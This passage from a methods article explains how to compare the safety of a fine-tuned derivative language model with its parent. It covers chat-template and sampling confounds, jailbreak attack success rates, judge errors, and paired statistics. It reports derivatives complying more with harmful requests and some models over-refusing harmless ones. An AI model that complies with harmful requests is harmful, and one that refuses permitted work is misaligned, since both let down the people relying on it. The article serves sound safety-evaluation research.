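Settings with a missing entry may still have been the same across models, because researchers who run every model with the same code often match settings they never mention. But readers cannot rule out a difference, and Pape and colleagues found that papers in this field often omit the engine.

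### Which losses survive a context objection?

A context objection is that two models differ in safety because of how someone ran them, not because of their weights. Some published safety losses are too large to explain this way. Goel and colleagues, for example, found a rise of more than 85 points after training on harmful data, and none of the template, sampling or engine changes described earlier shifted an aligned chat model's results by that much.

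Budathoki and colleagues found losses after distillation in chat format, and the template does not explain them because they appeared in both formats. The inoculation experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is also good evidence, because its controls got the same system prompts as the misaligned models. Their mixing experiment is slightly weaker evidence because it lacks the untuned parent's score with the coding prompt.

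Fraser and colleagues' results hold at both temperature settings, so the choice of temperature doesn't explain them, but they measure a loss of alignment only if the parents were instruct models. The gap between VibeThinker-3B and Qwen2.5-3B could still be due to context, namely the derivative's thinking.

In the audit, the best candidate for a real loss of safety is LeetCoder, a coding derivative of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its weights differ from the instruct model's by only 0.2 percent, so the audit probably compared it with the right parent. It scored 13.3 points lower than its parent on Safety, about six times the standard error, and 14.9 points lower on Cyber. Its acceptance rate for harmless requests was also 9 points higher, which fits a general shift towards compliance. However, the judges counted at least one of its answers as harmful even though it began with a refusal,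 and a missing or altered chat template could produce a gap of this size. Having people read a sample of the answers would check the judges' labels, and rerunning both models with the parent's template and fixed sampling settings would test whether the template caused the gap.

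## How should a parent and a derivative be compared?

Biologists have a similar problem when plants from two places differ in height. Genes or growing conditions could explain the difference, and measuring the plants where they grow cannot separate the two. In a common garden experiment, biologists grow plants from both places in one environment. *Metabolic plasticity and adaptive evolution in Fragaria vesca* explains that consistent differences between the groups then point to genes, provided that the researchers control for effects of the mother plants. In a reciprocal transplant, biologists grow each population in its own habitat and in the other's. *Plasticity leaves a phenotypic signature during local adaptation* lists the four resulting groups as population A in environment A, A in B, B in B and B in A.

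Testing both models in one shared context is like a common garden experiment with plants, and testing each model in both models' usual contexts is like a reciprocal transplant. The four groups of plants in a reciprocal transplant correspond to the four scores used to calculate the weights effect, the context effect and the interaction. *Conceptual issues in local adaptation* (Kawecki and Ebert, 2004) discusses both designs as ways to detect local adaptation, which appears in the interaction between population and habitat.

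A recent plant experiment shows why comparing ancestors and descendants in a single environment may not be enough. In *Garden, greenhouse, or climate chamber?*, Karitter, March-Salas and colleagues (2026) compared ancestors and descendants from one Belgian population of a grassland herb, using seeds collected in 1995 and 2018. They grew 360 plants across an outdoor garden, a greenhouse and a climate chamber. The descendants had larger rosettes than the ancestors only in the greenhouse, and they flowered later only in the climate chamber. A biologist who used only the greenhouse would have concluded that rosette size had evolved and flowering time had not.

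Models are easier to test than plants. A plant can grow in only one place at a time, so Karitter and colleagues had to put different individuals in each facility. A tester can load exact copies of a model's weights in every context and give them the same prompts. Running a model also leaves its weights unchanged, so one test does not affect the next. A tester can also change one part of the context at a time, for example by using the derivative's template with the parent's sampling settings, whereas a habitat comes as a whole.

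Lyu and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can be least safe in the format it was trained on. This differs from local adaptation in biology, where a plant does well in its home environment.

### Preparing the comparison

The tester should first confirm the parent, because no later step can correct for comparing the wrong weights. The tester can check the parent named on the model card using the distance between weight matrices, a measure from Han and Takahashi's audit. The tester should also record the exact revision of each repository, since an uploader can replace files without changing the name. A merged model has several parents, so the tester must state which one is the reference.

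The next step is to list the contexts, ideally the parent's native format, the derivative's training format, a minimal format and the intended deployment. For each one, the tester saves the template, system prompt and generation settings. It is best to choose the test prompts and the smallest meaningful difference before seeing any results. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they fixed their main tests and a margin of 3 points only after running the first two models. For a later set of 889 requests, they fixed the analysis before generating any answers.

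Before running either model, the tester should convert every prompt into token IDs, the numbers that identify tokens in a model's vocabulary, and compare the two models' lists, because prompts that look the same on screen can contain different tokens. The comparison can reveal a doubled start-of-text token, a missing marker for the assistant's turn or a system prompt that the tester didn't write. In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' tests, the templates for Qwen1.5-MoE and Moonlight inserted a default system message, and the template for GPT-OSS inserted the date. A tester who runs the two models on different days should therefore set the same date for both.

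Equal token IDs do not guarantee equal text, because a developer may have added tokens to the derivative's vocabulary or renumbered them. Converting the IDs back to text with each model's own tokenizer will reveal any difference. The tester should also check what the engine received, because Ollama added a token to finished prompts in Pape and colleagues' experiments. If the engine accepts token IDs directly, sending those instead of text removes one opportunity for the prompt to be changed.

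### Running both models, and the parent twice

Both models should then run in every context on the same engine version, precision and type of GPU, with the same batch size and the prompts in shuffled order. Sampling settings are part of each context. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends sampling more answers per question instead. A tester who expects people to use a model at temperature 0.7 should test it at that temperature.

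If the results differ between contexts, swapping individual files can show which part is responsible. The tester gives the parent the derivative's template but keeps the parent's generation file, and then does the reverse. The same two swaps on the derivative show whether its weights react the same way. The token lists need rechecking after each swap, because a control token missing from a model's vocabulary will break up into ordinary word fragments. Generation files often list the tokens that end an answer. With the wrong list, a model may write the user's next message after its answer, and the judge would read that message as part of the answer.

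Testers also need to run the parent twice in the same context, because the verdicts on its answers can change even when its weights and settings stay the same. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE twice with greedy decoding, 112 of 1,416 answers differed within the first 40 characters. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the judge's verdict changed on 36 of 472 jailbreak prompts, 17 in one direction and 19 in the other, so the attack success rate (ASR) moved by only two prompts. Without the rerun, a tester counting changed verdicts could have attributed all 36 to fine-tuning.

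*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also includes a test of a model against itself. The earlier method it adapts also used known positive controls. For a safety comparison, a positive control could be a copy of the parent trained to comply with harmful requests. If the test does not detect that model, then finding no change in another derivative is weak evidence that the derivative is safe.

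If the derivative comes as a compressed file, the tester should also run a copy of the parent converted with the same tool and settings, because conversion alone can have a large effect. In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' jailbreak test, the official four-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE had an attack success rate 8.5 points lower than the original, although it was also less accurate. If fine-tuning had raised the rate by the same amount and the developer had released only a four-bit file, a comparison with the 16-bit parent might have found no change.

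Plant researchers use a similar control. Seed storage and the mother plant's environment can affect offspring without any genetic change, so Karitter and colleagues first grew ancestors and descendants in the same conditions for one or two generations. Converting both models likewise gives them the same recent history. Training the parent on its own answers, as Fraser and colleagues did, controls for the effects of the fine-tuning procedure.

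### Who decides whether an answer is harmful?

A single judge, with its version and instructions fixed, should label all the answers without knowing which model or context produced them. Kadadekar's judge in the test of mixed batches, for example, received only the request and the answer. People should then read both answers wherever the verdict changed, because these changes determine the difference between the models. In the first batching experiment, this check confirmed only 17 of 63 suspected changes.

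Human labels can change a conclusion even when the annotators agree. In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' study, two annotators labelled 587 answers without knowing the experimental condition, and they agreed on 97.3 percent. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the automatic judge measured a rise of 6.6 points in attack success rate when fewer experts were active. The annotators found a rise of 2.5 points in clearly harmful answers, which could be chance. When they included partial compliance, the rise was 4.7 points and statistically significant. The judge had counted most partially compliant answers as harmful, so a tester needs to decide in advance whether to count them.

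Reviewers should check changes both towards and away from compliance. If they read only the answers that moved towards compliance, their corrections can only make the derivative look safer. They should also read a random sample of unchanged pairs, because a judge that wrongly marks both answers as safe can hide a real change.

### Incoherent answers are not refusals

Even harmless fine-tuning can leave a model unable to answer in sentences. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 safety questions. Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, train a model to answer with a single letter or with true or false. Qwen models trained on these two datasets often responded to safety questions with a single character that made no sense as an answer.

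Llama Guard 3 marked many of the incoherent answers as unsafe. After training on ARC, the best checkpoint of Qwen3 8B answered 91.0 percent of the science questions correctly, but the share of its answers flagged as unsafe rose from 6.8 to 35.8 percent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the large fluctuations after such training to incoherent answers and an unreliable judge, so much of this rise may be unrelated to the model's willingness to help with harm.

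They recommend always measuring perplexity, which is a rough check on coherence. Another language model, in their case GPT-2, reads the answer and calculates the probability $p_t$ of each token given the text before it. For an answer with $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Nonsense tends to have high perplexity, but text from a model stuck in a loop can have low perplexity because repetition is easy to predict. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues catch loops by flagging answers in which more than half of the three-word sequences repeat. Using both checks and then reading the flagged answers takes little work.

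Multiple-choice tests are a poor check for this problem. Many only compare the probabilities of the answer letters, and the Qwen model with 91.0 percent accuracy would have passed one. At least one capability test should require a few sentences of text. Harmless requests that look dangerous, such as the 250 in XSTest, are useful because they test both coherence and excessive refusal, but they cannot replace the harmful requests. When Qwen1.5-MoE ran with fewer experts, its refusals of harmless XSTest requests fell only from 24.0 to 18.8 percent, while its ASR under the jailbreak rose by 18.4 points.

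Unusable answers should have their own label. Suppose that of 400 answers, the judge finds 44 harmful and 20 others are incoherent or missing. The ASR is then 11 percent if all 20 count as safe and 16 percent if all count as harmful. If the conclusion depends on which figure is used, the tester needs a different test for that model. For a derivative that only answers multiple-choice questions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety requests in that form. The tester must give the parent the rewritten requests too, because the multiple-choice format alone can bypass refusal.

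Capability scores also help to judge safety repairs such as SafeLoRA, which changes a fine-tuned model's update to better match the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on school mathematics.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy, percent | Answers flagged as unsafe, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 45.94 | 5.11 |
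| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.46 | 6.93 |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.73 | 2.50 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.78 | 3.18 |

The safest version lost most of what the model had learned, so a comparison on safety alone would favour a derivative that performs its task poorly. The most accurate version kept nearly all the improvement and still gave less than half as many unsafe answers as the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

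The request set and the judge need the same care, because either can change the result. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on mathematics, the final derivative looked safer than its parent on the SORRY-Bench request set but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. As a small Llama model was trained on general instructions, its harmfulness score from Llama Guard fell, but its compliance score from a different judge rose overall. Using two request sets, and a second judge on a sample of answers, would reveal such disagreements.

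### A worked comparison on 400 prompts

Suppose a tester gives a hypothetical parent and derivative the same 400 harmful requests in the parent's native format. The table counts the requests by what each model did. Any answer that did not fulfil the request counts as a refusal.

| | Derivative refuses | Derivative complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent refuses | 350 | 30 | 380 |
| Parent complies | 6 | 14 | 20 |
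| Total | 356 | 44 | 400 |

The parent's ASR is 20 out of 400, or 5.0 percent, and the derivative's is 44 out of 400, or 11.0 percent. The weights effect is 6.0 points. It depends only on the requests whose verdict changed. With $b$ as the number that moved to compliance, $c$ as the number that moved to refusal and $n$ as the number of requests, the effect and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

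With $b=30$ and $c=6$, the standard error is 1.47 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is plus or minus 2.9 points. A tester who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of requests would get plus or minus 3.7 points. The paired interval is narrower because some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer from either model, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference. Without pairing, the tester would need about 670 requests per model to get the same precision.

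McNemar's test checks whether the changes could be due to chance. If the new weights had no tendency in either direction, each of the 36 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would then be about 7 in 100,000. The calculation leaves out the 364 unchanged requests, so the test does not measure the size of the effect, and the tester should also report the difference and its interval.

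A difference that could be due to chance does not show that the derivative inherited its parent's safety. Suppose the tester decides in advance that differences below 3 percentage points do not matter. With 100 requests, 3 changes towards compliance and 2 towards refusal give a difference of 1 point and a 90 percent interval from −2.7 to +4.7. The data are consistent with no change, but also with a loss of safety large enough to matter. With 400 requests, 10 changes towards compliance and 6 towards refusal also give a difference of 1 point, but the interval runs from −0.6 to +2.6. This interval lies entirely within the margin, so the tester can call the two models equivalent for this purpose. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use the same rule with a 3-point margin.

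These formulas assume the requests are independent. If the 400 prompts were 80 requests in five wordings each, and the five always changed together, the interval would grow from 2.9 to 6.4 points and the 6-point effect could be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resamples whole questions. The tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the wordings of each one together, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, offers paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

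### Why prompts and training runs are separate sources of uncertainty

The interval of 2.9 points shows how much the result could change with other harmful requests of the same kind. It covers only this derivative. If a developer repeated the training with another random seed, the weights would differ and the loss of safety might too. Testing this derivative on more prompts cannot show how large that difference would be.

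A training recipe is like a population in the plant experiments, and each training run is like one plant from it. Running exact copies of one model is like measuring the same plant repeatedly. It improves the measurement of that model but reveals nothing about other runs of the same recipe.

Suppose a developer trains the invented derivative with five seeds and finds weights effects of 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10 points on the same 400 prompts. The average is still 6.0. The spread between the runs gives a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 3.6 points for the recipe's average effect on these prompts, but a different set of prompts might shift all five results together. A general claim about the recipe therefore has to allow for variation between both runs and prompts. A tester with a single public download can only make a claim about that file.

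Randomly sampling answers adds a third source of noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures separately from the noise from the choice of questions. More answers per prompt reduce the sampling noise, but only more prompts or more training runs reduce the other two.

### Estimating the interaction

Suppose the tester then runs the same 400 requests in the derivative's training format. The parent fulfils 32 of them and the derivative 100, so the weights effect in this format is 17.0 points. The interaction is 17.0 − 6.0, or 11.0 points. To find its uncertainty, the tester calculates the change between parent and derivative for each request in each format, subtracts one format's change from the other's, and measures how much the results vary across requests. If the changes in the two formats are unrelated, the interval is about plus or minus 5.1 points. It is narrower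 if the same requests tend to change in both formats.

A mixed model handles several contexts, prompts and training runs together. Let $D$ be 1 for the derivative and 0 for the parent, and let $C$ be 1 for the derivative's context and 0 for the parent's. The probability $p$ of a harmful answer then follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_W D + \beta_C C + \beta_I DC + u_{\text{prompt}} + D\,v_{\text{run}}$$

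The coefficient $\beta_W$ is the weights effect in the parent's context, $\beta_C$ is the context effect on the parent, and $\beta_I$ is the interaction, all in log-odds. The term $u$ gives each prompt its own baseline, since some requests are easier to refuse, and $v$ lets each training run be somewhat more or less safe than average. The model is called mixed because it combines fixed coefficients with these random terms. For the random terms, it mainly estimates how widely they vary.

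The formula includes only the minimum terms. If fine-tuning affects some prompts much more than others, or if some runs react more strongly to the context, the model needs further random terms for these differences. Leaving them out can make the interval for $\beta_I$ too narrow. The model cannot estimate the variation between training runs from a single run, and five runs give only a rough estimate. With very few harmful answers, the fit may be unstable, and resampling whole prompts is safer.

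As in the Llama example, the conclusion depends on the scale. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 2.3 in the parent's format and by 3.8 in the derivative's. The second factor is 1.6 times the first, but if the changes in the two formats are unrelated, the interval for this ratio runs from 0.9 to 2.8, so it includes 1, meaning no difference. The interaction is therefore clear in percentage points but uncertain in odds. A tester can use the percentage-point results to estimate how many more harmful answers each format will produce, but these data do not establish that the new format makes the training itself more damaging.

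### What to publish

The main results can fit in a short table like the one below, which continues the invented example. Each pair of values lists the first model or run, then the second. Unusable answers are counts out of 400.

| Comparison | ASR, percent | Difference, points | Moved to compliance / refusal | Unusable answers | Harmless requests refused, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and derivative, parent's format | 5.0 / 11.0 | +6.0 ± 2.9 | 30 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 9 / 6 |
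| Parent and derivative, derivative's format | 8.0 / 25.0 | +17.0 ± 4.2 | 76 / 8 | 4 / 3 | 11 / 5 |
| Parent and its rerun, parent's format | 5.0 / 5.5 | +0.5 ± 1.4 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 9 / 9 |
| Parent and converted parent, parent's format | 5.0 / 4.5 | −0.5 ± 1.8 | 6 / 8 | 2 / 4 | 9 / 10 |

Neither the rerun nor the conversion comes close to explaining the 6-point effect in the first row, and there are too few unusable answers to account for it. Readers can also calculate the 20-point as-shipped difference and split it in either order.

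They will need the settings as well. Most of the items in the next table appear in Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' reproducibility checklist.

| Part of the test | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact revision and weight format of each, evidence for the parent, conversion tool and version |
| Input | Template files, system prompts, inserted dates, and the number of prompts with identical token IDs |
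| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p, repetition penalty, answers per prompt, seeds |
| Length | Limit, typical and longest answers, share of answers that hit the limit, tokens that end an answer |
| Engine | Name and version, precision, GPU, batch size, caching, active experts |
| Judging | Judge and version, its instructions and settings, the text it received, rule for unusable answers, agreement with people |
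| Analysis | Verdict for every prompt in every run, margin chosen in advance, number of training runs |

The length row follows Verma, who recommends using a separate set of prompts to raise the token limit until almost no answers hit it and the score stops changing. With Qwen3 8B on school mathematics, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2 percent of answers, and accuracy was 51.55 percent. At 512 tokens, 3.0 percent of answers hit the limit, and accuracy was 92.04 percent. For models that reason before answering, the tester should report the length of the reasoning separately.

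The record should also include the scoring rule for each capability test. Verma scored the same Qwen3 answers with three rules for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent.

Other researchers can repeat the paired analysis if they have the verdict for each prompt. Testers can publish these verdicts without the models' answers, which may contain harmful instructions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues plan to release prompt identifiers and labels openly and share the raw outputs only on request.

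### A cheaper version

Comparing a parent and a derivative often takes less computing time than one might expect. In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' main study, one job generated 7,080 answers on a single GPU in 12 to 24 minutes, and judging them took another 17 to 24 minutes. Testing two models in two contexts with 400 prompts requires only 1,600 answers. Larger models, long reasoning and repeated sampling require more computing time, but for a small model, most of the effort goes into preparing the contexts and reading answers.

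A tester who still needs to cut a run can omit the one that tests the derivative in the parent's format. The remaining three give the as-shipped difference and one way to divide it between format and weights. In the invented example, moving the parent to the derivative's format adds 3 points, and then switching to the derivative's weights adds 17. But without the fourth run, the tester cannot measure the interaction between format and weights, and would not know that restoring the parent's format lowers the derivative's ASR from 25 to 11 percent.

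An evaluator who can do only two runs should test both models in the intended deployment. This estimates the effect of the weights in the setting where most users will use the model, but it doesn't measure the difference between the models as shipped or show how they behave in other formats. The result supports a claim such as "less safe than its parent in this setup".

The comparison can also use fewer prompts. With 200 instead of 400 and the same proportions, the interval in the worked example grows from 2.9 to 4.1 points, so the test could still detect a 6-point loss but usually not a 3-point one. Comparing token IDs needs no GPU, and reading twenty answers from each model takes less than an hour, so skipping either saves little. The parent's rerun can use half the prompts, and a derivative with uncompressed weights needs no conversion control.
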